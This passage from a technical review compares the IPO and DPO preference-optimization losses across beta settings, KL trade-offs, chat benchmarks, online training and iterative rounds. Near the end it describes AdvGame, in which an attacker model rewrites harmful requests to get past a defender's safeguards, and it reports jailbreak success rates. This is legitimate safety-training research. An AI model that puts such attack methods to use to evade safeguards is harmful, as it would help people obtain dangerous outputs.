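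They trained with six losses, two learning rates and $\beta$ values ranging from 0.01 to 100. They plotted the win rate of every checkpoint against its KL divergence, pooling all the $\beta$ values for each loss. The opponent was a policy they had trained against the same preference model with an online version of IPO.

For all six losses, quality rose and then fell, peaking at about the same level and about the same KL divergence. The squared loss reached this peak at a $\beta$ near 1, while most of the others reached it at a $\beta$ near 10.

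In the logistic runs, changing $\beta$ could have the same effect as changing the training time. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, the policy soon reached a high KL divergence and poor quality. With a $\beta$ of 100, it stayed so close to the reference model that it had trouble reaching the peak. Between these extremes, the points from neighbouring $\beta$ values formed one curve, and a developer could reach a given point on it with a small $\beta$ and a short run or with a larger $\beta$ and a longer run.

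Each win rate was measured on 256 prompts from the training set, so the curves could hide a difference of a few points between losses. The same model was also both labeller and judge, which removes a source of error that real projects face.

In a second test, closer to ordinary practice, Tang and colleagues trained on the original human labels. PaLM 2 compared the trained models' summaries with the reference model's on 2,000 examples, which reduced the standard error to about 1 point. Peak quality was again similar across the losses, and this time nearly all of them did best at a $\beta$ between 0.1 and 1. In direct comparisons at a $\beta$ of 0.1, the losses mostly performed about equally well.

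### A better trade-off, or a stronger restraint?

The four studies differ in what they compare as well as in what they found.

| Study | Policy | Judge | Pairs processed per run | Basis of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | T5, 770M | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 640,000 | One $\beta$ per loss, over time |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia, 1B to 6.9B | GPT-4 Turbo | 92,000 | Seven $\beta$ values, against KL divergence and over time |
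| Tang and colleagues, first test | T5, 700M | 11B preference model | about 640,000 | All $\beta$ values pooled, against KL divergence |
| Shi and colleagues | 7B and 35B | Reward model | up to 62,600 or 100,000 and more | Six settings per loss, against likelihood and over time |

By Tang and colleagues' conversion rule, IPO restrains the policy more strongly at any shared value of $\beta$, so the lower KL divergence that Rafailov and colleagues found for IPO at the same $\beta$ does not show that it has a better trade-off. This may also explain why IPO hardly declined at 6.9 billion parameters, as its runs may not have gone far enough to pass the peak.

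The mismatch is larger in the curves Agarwal and colleagues published. Under the conversion rule, the squared loss at a $\beta$ of 0.5 corresponds to the logistic loss at a $\beta$ of 1. They plotted the logistic loss at a $\beta$ of 0.1, so it started with a tenth of the squared loss's restraint. That setting corresponds to a squared loss with a target of 20 instead of 2.

In a long run, $\beta$ also affects how far the logistic loss pushes the margin before its slope fades. The slope falls to 1 per cent of its starting value at a margin of 53 when $\beta$ is 0.1, at 5.3 when $\beta$ is 1, and at 0.53 when $\beta$ is 10. A logistic run with $\beta$ set to 1 might have ended with margins close to those of the squared loss. Agarwal and colleagues included that value in their search but plotted only the best value.

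Agarwal and colleagues did not try a $\beta$ above 1. Tang and colleagues found that the logistic loss often did best near 10 in their test with relabelled data, but the best values were between 0.1 and 1 in their test with human labels, which more closely resembles Agarwal and colleagues' experiment. This weakens the objection that higher values should have been tried. Still, the $\beta$ that gives the highest peak is not necessarily the one that keeps quality high for 20,000 steps, and a stronger restraint could have made quality more stable at a somewhat lower peak.

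One result from Agarwal and colleagues still favours IPO after this correction. The squared loss performed about equally well at all three $\beta$ values, which set targets of 10, 2 and 1. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, where the target was 10, its initial restraint was only twice that of the logistic run that collapsed. If this run was as stable as the one they plotted, stronger initial restraint is unlikely to fully explain IPO's stability.

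The learning rate probably accounts for part of the remaining disagreement. Tang and colleagues used learning rates of 0.00001 and 0.00003. Xu and colleagues showed that DPO's margin on an idealized pair grows with the logarithm of training time, which implies that a learning rate ten times higher adds about 23 to the margin at a $\beta$ of 0.1. The learning rate does not change IPO's target margin.

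The evidence suggests that both losses offer about the same trade-off between quality and KL divergence, but that IPO's results depend less on when training stops. Tang and colleagues found little difference between the best points that each loss can reach, while Agarwal and colleagues found a large difference at the end of a long run in one setting. A developer who evaluates checkpoints often and keeps the best one would gain little from IPO, but one who has to fix the number of steps in advance could gain a lot if the target margin is not too large.

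### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Giving both methods the same $\beta$ or training them to the same loss is not enough. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, shows that DPO's $\beta$ both sets the strength of the restraint and multiplies the slope of the loss, so a smaller $\beta$ also means smaller steps.

Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on the HelpSteer3 dataset by plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate. The final KL divergence was 0.54 per token at a $\beta$ of 0.01 and 0.83 at 0.002, as expected with a weaker restraint. At still smaller values of $\beta$, the steps were so small that the policy hardly moved from the reference model. Some runs had nearly identical loss curves but KL divergences that differed several-fold, because DPO's loss depends only on the product $\beta h$.

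To explain this, Kruzhilov assumes that training on a pair effectively stops when the slope drops below some threshold $s$, which is lower for longer runs. Setting DPO's slope equal to $s$ gives a final margin of

$$h = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{s} - 1\right)$$

if $\beta$ is above $2s$, and zero otherwise. The same rule applied to the squared loss $(\beta h - 1)^2$ gives $h = 1/\beta - s/(2\beta^2)$. The next table uses a threshold of 0.0006, about what Kruzhilov estimated for these runs, and one ten times lower to represent a longer run.

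| $\beta$ | DPO, $s = 0.0006$ | DPO, $s = 0.00006$ | IPO, $s = 0.0006$ | IPO, $s = 0.00006$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0 | 2,752 | 700 | 970 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 511 | 97 | 99.7 |
| 0.1 | 51 | 74 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 9.7 | 1 | 1 |

For $\beta$ values of 0.01 and above, IPO ends close to its target in both cases, while DPO's margin depends on how long the run lasts. IPO loses this advantage at very small $\beta$ values, where the factor of $\beta$ in this form of the loss also shrinks IPO's steps. The calculation treats each pair separately and assumes plain gradient descent. All four studies above used optimizers that rescale gradients, which hides part of the effect.

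A fair test should therefore compare quality at equal KL divergence, measured on the policy's own responses. It should also cover a wide enough range of settings that neither method does best at the edge of its range. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) used this design in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* to compare variants of DPO, but did not include IPO. They trained Gemma 2 2B on a set of dialogues at several values of $\beta$ and examined each method's trade-off between win rate and KL divergence.

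The amount of preference data should match as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied how far a policy can usefully move when it learns from $M$ comparisons. In their model, the achievable gain in quality grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Moving further than about $\log M$ brings no more gain and risks overoptimization. Ten times as much data therefore raises the useful KL divergence by only about 2.3. They tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and it fitted well. Their experiments optimized separate reward models of up to 4 billion parameters, so they don't show whether DPO and IPO follow the same law. But they do suggest that a KL divergence which is safe on one dataset can be excessive on a smaller one.

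A fair comparison also requires the same starting model, labels, judge and number of training steps for both losses, with a learning rate tuned for each. Both losses should handle log-probabilities the same way, either summing or averaging them. A researcher who picks the best checkpoint should choose it on one set of prompts and report its quality on another, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. It also helps to report the final checkpoint, where IPO's advantage should appear, alongside the best one.

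### Newer work and larger models

More recent work treats overoptimization as a problem that IPO shares with DPO. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025) traces it to training on a fixed dataset, where the restraint on the policy weakens as its responses drift away from those in the dataset.

Their remedy is to multiply each pair's loss by a weight,

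$$w = \frac{\pi(\text{chosen})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{chosen})} \cdot \frac{\pi(\text{rejected})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rejected})},$$

with a cap to stop a few pairs from dominating. At the start of training every weight is 1. If the policy later gives the chosen response half of its original probability and the rejected one a tenth, the weight drops to 0.05. The pair then has little influence, because the policy would rarely produce either response. When the recorded responses come from the reference model, the uncapped weights make the average loss equal to the one that fresh samples from the policy would give.

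Nguyen and colleagues report that this method reduces overoptimization, especially when regularization is weak, and that it outperforms other methods designed to do the same. A finite target does not stop probability from shifting to responses that no rater has seen, and this method addresses that weakness.

There is less evidence from larger models. The largest policy in any of these experiments is the 35-billion-parameter model of Shi and colleagues. On the proprietary dataset, its IPO run with the widest gap lost entropy and win probability after about 500 steps, so size alone doesn't protect IPO from a poor setting. But Shi and colleagues plotted quality against likelihood, not KL divergence, so their results don't show whether IPO has a better trade-off at that scale. The largest policy for which these studies plot quality against KL divergence under both losses is the 6.9-billion-parameter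 Pythia model from 2024.

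## Results on chat benchmarks and with fresh samples

IPO usually scores slightly lower than DPO when chat models train on a fixed dataset, but it has matched or beaten DPO when the policy trains on its own fresh responses. The source of the responses seems to matter more than the choice between the two losses.

### Chat models trained on fixed pairs

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with nine preference methods, including IPO, DPO and their own SimPO. They used a base and an instruct version of each model. They fine-tuned the base version on public chat data and then trained it on UltraFeedback's pairs. The instruct version was the developer's finished chat model. For this version, they made new pairs by sampling five answers to each prompt from the model itself and using a small ranking model to pick the best and the worst.

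The table gives win rates in per cent on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length, and on Arena-Hard. In Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 500 technical questions with those of an earlier GPT-4.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, before | DPO | IPO | Arena-Hard, before | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 8.4 | 15.1 | 11.8 | 1.3 | 10.4 | 7.5 |
| Mistral instruct | 17.1 | 26.8 | 20.3 | 12.6 | 16.3 | 16.2 |
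| Llama 3 base | 6.2 | 18.2 | 14.4 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 17.8 |
| Llama 3 instruct | 26.0 | 40.3 | 35.6 | 22.3 | 32.6 | 30.5 |

IPO improved all four models but trailed DPO on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.3 to 6.5 points. The two methods are closer to a tie on Arena-Hard, since chance could account for differences of 2 or 3 points on 500 questions. On MT-Bench, with GPT-4 as the judge, IPO scored 0.1 to 0.3 lower than DPO on the base models and 0.2 to 0.3 higher on the instruct models. Meng and colleagues suspect that gaps of this size on MT-Bench are mostly random.

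Without the correction for length, IPO trailed by only 1.3 to 4.6 points on AlpacaEval 2. The correction widened the gap on every model, which suggests that IPO's answers were longer.

Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the rest of IPO's shortfall. Meng and colleagues write that they tuned each method thoroughly and report its best result. They give IPO's loss in its original form, without averaging over tokens. They also found that many variants of DPO had no advantage over the original, so IPO isn't unusual in falling short.

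SimPO had the highest AlpacaEval 2 score on all four models. Like IPO, it has a target margin, but it uses a logistic loss instead of a squared one. SimPO's averaging over tokens seems to matter more than the target. On the Mistral base model, removing the averaging cut SimPO's score from 21.5 to 11.9, almost exactly IPO's score, while setting the target to zero only cut it to 16.8. So IPO's lower score may have more to do with length than with the squared loss. As Meng and colleagues raised the target, SimPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell.

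#### Three starting points

Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, tested how much IPO depends on the starting model. They trained three versions of Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback: the pretrained model, which only continues text; a version with supervised fine-tuning; and the instruct model. Besides DPO and IPO, they ran KTO, which learns from single responses marked as good or bad, and CPO, which drops the reference model and adds a term that raises the chosen response's probability. These are the MT-Bench scores:

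| Starting model | DPO | IPO | KTO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 4.92 | 3.11 | 6.10 | 6.06 |
| With supervised fine-tuning | 6.75 | 6.18 | 6.65 | 6.40 |
| Instruct | 7.51 | 7.60 | 7.51 | 7.08 |

IPO ranked last from the first two starting points and first from the third, though a lead of 0.09 means little. The pattern was similar on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. When training started from the pretrained model, the model trained with IPO solved 19.9 per cent of the problems, against 36.0 per cent for DPO. When training started from the instruct model, IPO's figure was 38.1 per cent and DPO's was 33.6 per cent.

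Tuning could explain much more here. Saeidi and colleagues used a regularization strength of 0.1 throughout and report no search over other values. If their code summed log-probabilities, IPO's target was 5 for a whole answer. A pretrained model has to change a lot to behave like an assistant, and that target may have kept it too close to where it started. But they used Hugging Face's TRL library, and if their version averaged log-probabilities, the target was 5 per token and this explanation fails.

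All four methods, including IPO, did best on MT-Bench when trained on between 1,000 and 10,000 of the 63,000 available pairs. This suggests that IPO's finite target didn't protect it from the effects of further training.

### Online IPO

Calandriello and colleagues replaced the fixed dataset with a loop:

1. Sample two responses to a prompt from the current policy.
2. Use a preference model, trained beforehand on recorded comparisons, to estimate the probability $p$ that the first response is better.
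3. Compute IPO's loss twice, once with each response as the chosen one, and weight the two results by $p$ and $1-p$.
4. Update the policy and start again.

The loss and the target of $1/(2\tau)$ stay the same, but step 3 uses a probability $p$ instead of a single label, so the best margin for a pair on its own is $(2p-1)/(2\tau)$, as it would be with a split vote.

The larger change is to $\mu$, the distribution that produces the responses. It is now the policy itself, so the closed form for IPO's optimum has the policy on both sides:

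$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,p(y \succ \pi)/\tau}.$$

#### Why the optimum is an equilibrium

Calandriello and colleagues interpret this condition as the solution of a game in which two players each choose a policy. A player's payoff is the probability that their response beats their opponent's, minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence of their own policy from the reference model, plus $\tau$ times the same divergence for their opponent's policy.

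A player can't affect the opponent's divergence, so the best choice against a fixed opponent $\mu$ is the policy that maximizes the ordinary IPO objective. A policy that satisfies the condition above is the best choice against itself. If both players adopt it, neither can gain by switching, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

The average update in Online IPO provably points in the same direction as the update in self-play, where a policy learns to beat a copy of itself. Online DPO generally has a different solution from Online IPO. When there are only two possible responses, the two methods have the same solution only if raters are evenly split between the responses.

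The earlier example of three responses shows how the equilibrium can change the result. A beats both B and C with probability 0.55, and B beats C with probability 0.95. With a uniform $\mu$, a uniform reference model and $\tau = 0.1$, offline IPO gives A a probability of 0.26, B 0.70 and C 0.03.

Online IPO gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.54, 0.41 and 0.05. As the policy stops producing C, beating C counts for less, and A moves ahead of B. This happens only when C's probability is below one ninth, which requires fairly weak regularization. With $\tau$ at 1, the policy still produces C too often.

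Fresh samples can also widen the margins between good responses. Suppose a prompt has 100 possible responses, two of them always beat the other 98, and raters prefer one of these two to the other 75 per cent of the time. With a uniform $\mu$, the two good responses have nearly the same average win rate, so at a $\tau$ of 0.1 the margin between them is only 0.05. If the samples instead come from a policy that produces only the two good responses, the margin is 2.5. Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result for Bradley-Terry preferences with a few good responses and a long tail of poor ones.

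#### IPO-MD

Calandriello and colleagues also propose IPO-MD, which samples from a blend of the policy and the reference model. For a mixing weight $m$ between 0 and 1, the sampling distribution is proportional to

$$\pi(y)^{1-m}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{m}.$$

Setting $m$ to 0 gives Online IPO, and setting it to 1 draws every response from the reference model. The name comes from Nash-MD, an earlier online method with the same sampling scheme and solution. At that solution, the blend (not the trained policy) is the equilibrium of the game with $\tau$ raised to $\tau/(1-m)$, so the regularization is a third stronger when $m$ is 0.25. Sampling whole responses from this blend isn't feasible, so the method blends the two models' scores for each next token, which gives a slightly different distribution.

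In a summarization test, Calandriello and colleagues trained a policy with 770 million parameters, using a 3-billion-parameter preference model to label its samples. They tried five values of $\tau$, from 0.1 to 10, picked the best checkpoint for each method, and repeated the training with three random seeds. They used PaLM 2 to judge the summaries. Online IPO beat both online DPO and an online version of SLiC in 60.8 per cent of comparisons. It beat IPO-MD in 51.5 per cent, a lead within the variation between seeds.

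With weak regularization, IPO and DPO performed about equally well. As $\tau$ grew, IPO's score fell faster than DPO's, which would be expected if the same value of $\tau$ regularizes IPO more strongly. The test covers only one task and one small policy, but it favors IPO more clearly than any of the offline chat results do.

### One loss, two sources of samples

Google DeepMind's *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* uses IPO's loss for both online and offline training, so the main difference is the source of the responses. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human raters, both to label the original pairs and later to judge the policies. The offline runs trained a policy directly on the labelled pairs. The online runs used the same pairs to train a second, smaller preference model, which then labelled the policy's fresh responses.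 Both kinds of training therefore started from the same preference information.

The experiments covered summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on anonymous models' answers. On all four datasets, quality rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from the reference model grew. At the same divergence, online training generally produced better responses than offline training, and it reached a higher peak on every dataset. Its lead was largest for summaries and helpful dialogue. The researchers tried several learning rates, regularization strengths and run lengths offline but only one configuration online, so tuning can't explain the lead.

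One possible explanation they tested was that online training exposes the policy to a wider range of responses. They saved every labelled pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. In random order, the pairs were little better than the ordinary offline dataset, except on Chatbot Arena. Slight shuffling did no harm, so the policy seems to benefit from training on responses reasonably soon after it would have produced them.

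Offline training hardly improved on the starting model even when both responses in each pair came from the final, much better online policy. This counts against another possible explanation, that the original responses were too poor. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better. IPO's closed form doesn't predict this, probably because it assumes that the dataset covers everything the reference model might produce.

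The most surprising result is that online policies wrote better responses than offline ones, even though they had a positive margin on fewer of the dataset's pairs (slightly under half, compared with 60 to 70 per cent). A policy can therefore write good responses without being near IPO's target margin on those pairs, so a developer can't judge its writing by how well it fits them.

Increasing the policy's size to 3 and then 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap between online and offline training only slowly. The gap is not specific to IPO, since it also appeared, except on Chatbot Arena, with a simple loss that only raises the probability of the chosen response.

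### Drift over many rounds

Developers often train in rounds. They collect responses from the current model, label them, train a new model on the labels, and repeat. Many also replace the reference model between rounds, in which case IPO's target limits how far the model moves in each round but not how far it moves in total.

Suppose two responses start out equally likely, raters always prefer the first, and $\tau$ is 1. One round of IPO produces a margin of 0.5. If each new policy becomes the reference model for the next round, each round adds another 0.5, so the margin over the original model is 10 after 20 rounds.

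Chen and colleagues analyse such rounds with three settings:

- $\alpha$ is the current policy's weight in the next reference model, which is proportional to $\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}$. At 0 the reference model never changes, and at 1 each new policy replaces it.
- $\lambda$ is the share of responses that come from the current policy. The rest come from a fixed source.
- $\tau$ is the regularization strength in each round.

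In the two-response example, the margin settles at $1/(2\tau(1-\alpha))$ if $\alpha$ is below 1. With $\tau$ at 1, that is 0.5 when the reference model is fixed, 5 when $\alpha$ is 0.9 and 50 when $\alpha$ is 0.99. When $\alpha$ is 1, the margin grows without limit.

#### Collapse and oscillation

Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for any number of responses, provided that raters have a consistent ranking and that a response wins more often the further it ranks above its opponent. If $\alpha$ is 1, the probability of the top response approaches 1 over the rounds, and mixing in responses from a varied, fixed source doesn't prevent this. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the other responses keep some probability, which shrinks as $\lambda/(\tau(1-\alpha))$ grows. This loss of variety matters little if the task has one correct answer, but it matters a great deal if the developer wants varied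 responses.

Cyclic preferences cause a different problem. Let A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each with probability $\tfrac12 + a$. The uniform policy is then an equilibrium, but small departures from it grow whenever

$$\alpha^2 + \frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\tau^2} > 1.$$

If the policy leans towards A, most of the next round's comparisons involve A, and C gains because it beats A. Then B gains because it beats C, and the policy keeps cycling without settling. When the winner in each pairing is preferred 90 per cent of the time, $\alpha$ is 0 and $\lambda$ is 1, the policy cycles at any $\tau$ below about 0.23, which includes the common setting of 0.1.

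This doesn't contradict the equilibrium result for Online IPO, because an equilibrium can exist without training reaching it. Each of these rounds moves the policy all the way to the best reply to the previous policy, which can overshoot the equilibrium. Online IPO takes one small step before it samples again, so overshooting is less likely.

Chen and colleagues also give a condition that guarantees convergence to a single policy from any starting point:

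$$\alpha + \frac{\lambda}{2\tau}\,\big\|P - \tfrac12\big\|_2 < 1.$$

$P$ is the table of preference probabilities. The norm is the largest singular value of this table after subtracting one half from every entry, and it measures how strong the preferences are. In the 90 per cent cycle the norm is about 0.69, so with $\alpha$ at 0 and $\lambda$ at 1, a $\tau$ above 0.35 is enough to stabilize training. With $\alpha$ at 0.5, $\tau$ has to be above 0.69. A developer can therefore stabilize training by raising $\tau$, using more responses from a fixed source, or keeping the reference model closer to the original.

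Chen and colleagues simulated these updates without training a language model. They took prompts with four scored responses from the HelpSteer dataset and turned differences in score into preference probabilities. This gave 4,924 tables with a strong ranking and 118 with cycles. Over 3,000 rounds, raising $\alpha$ or $\lambda/\tau$ produced larger oscillations on the cyclic tables, on average, and pushed the policy towards a single response on the ranked ones. The cycles come partly from the method, since they chose at random which quality to compare for each pair. The simulation supports the formulas, but it doesn't show how often real training runs oscillate. They found the same two problems in their analysis of DPO, so neither is specific to the squared loss.

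### Use in safety training

IPO-MD reappears in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, a December 2025 paper from Meta's FAIR laboratory and the University of Tübingen. The paper's method, AdvGame, trains two language models together. One model, the attacker, rewrites harmful requests to get past the defender's safeguards, and rewrites harmless ones so that the defender wrongly refuses them. The defender learns to help with the harmless requests and to steer the harmful ones towards safe information. Another model judges pairs of outputs.

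The paper tests an IPO-MD version and a DPO-MD version, which uses DPO's loss. Both sample from a running average of the model's recent weights instead of a blend with the reference model. The table shows results for a defender based on Qwen2.5-7B. Its middle three columns give the percentage of attacks that succeeded on three safety benchmarks, so lower is better.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard win rate |
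|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 | 55.5 |
| IPO-MD | 4.7 | 7.8 | 13.0 | 64.4 |
| DPO-MD | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 | 61.3 |
| DPO, sampling from the current weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 60.6 |

IPO and DPO gave similar results. The choice of sampling model mattered much more, at least with DPO's loss, and slightly older weights worked better than the current ones in these experiments. The researchers suggest that averaging keeps recent changes from affecting the models too much. The paper's main results use DPO-MD. The paper shows that researchers at Meta, a large developer, have used IPO for safety training, but not that Meta uses it for the models it releases.

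Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, adapt IPO to a case with two kinds of label, one for helpfulness and one for harm. Their method, PD-IPO, maximizes the probability that raters find a response more helpful than one from the reference model, while limiting the probability that they find it more harmful. For two responses $y$ and $y'$, the target margin is

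$$\frac{\big[a_{\text{help}}(y) - a_{\text{help}}(y')\big] - w\big[a_{\text{harm}}(y) - a_{\text{harm}}(y')\big]}{\tau}.$$

Each $a$ is an estimated average win rate against the reference model's responses, where "winning" on harm means being judged more harmful. The weight $w$ sets how heavily harm counts, and the full algorithm raises it when the policy exceeds the limit. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.1, $w$ is 1, and one response has win rates of 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for harm, while the other has 0.4 and 0.1. Helpfulness alone would give a target of +4 for the first response over the second. Harm subtracts 8, so the target is −4 and training favours the second, safer response.

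So the target varies between pairs. But the limit on harm applies to the average over all responses, so a policy can satisfy it and still occasionally give a very harmful answer.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and scored its responses with separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness. With $w$ fixed at 0.75, PD-IPO scored 6.2 for helpfulness and 16.1 for harmlessness. Their DPO-based version, tested at four weights, scored at most 3.6 for helpfulness and 13.6 for harmlessness. On Qwen2.5-7B, PD-IPO scored 17.1 for harmlessness, against at most 8.3 for the DPO-based version. But the DPO-based version scored higher for helpfulness at its lowest weight, 4.8 against 3.2.

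The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the squared loss. PD-IPO learned from repeated comparisons of responses sampled from the reference model, while the DPO-based version learned from the pairs in an existing safety dataset. Some of PD-IPO's lead may therefore come from better estimates of the preferences and from training on responses closer to the policy's own.
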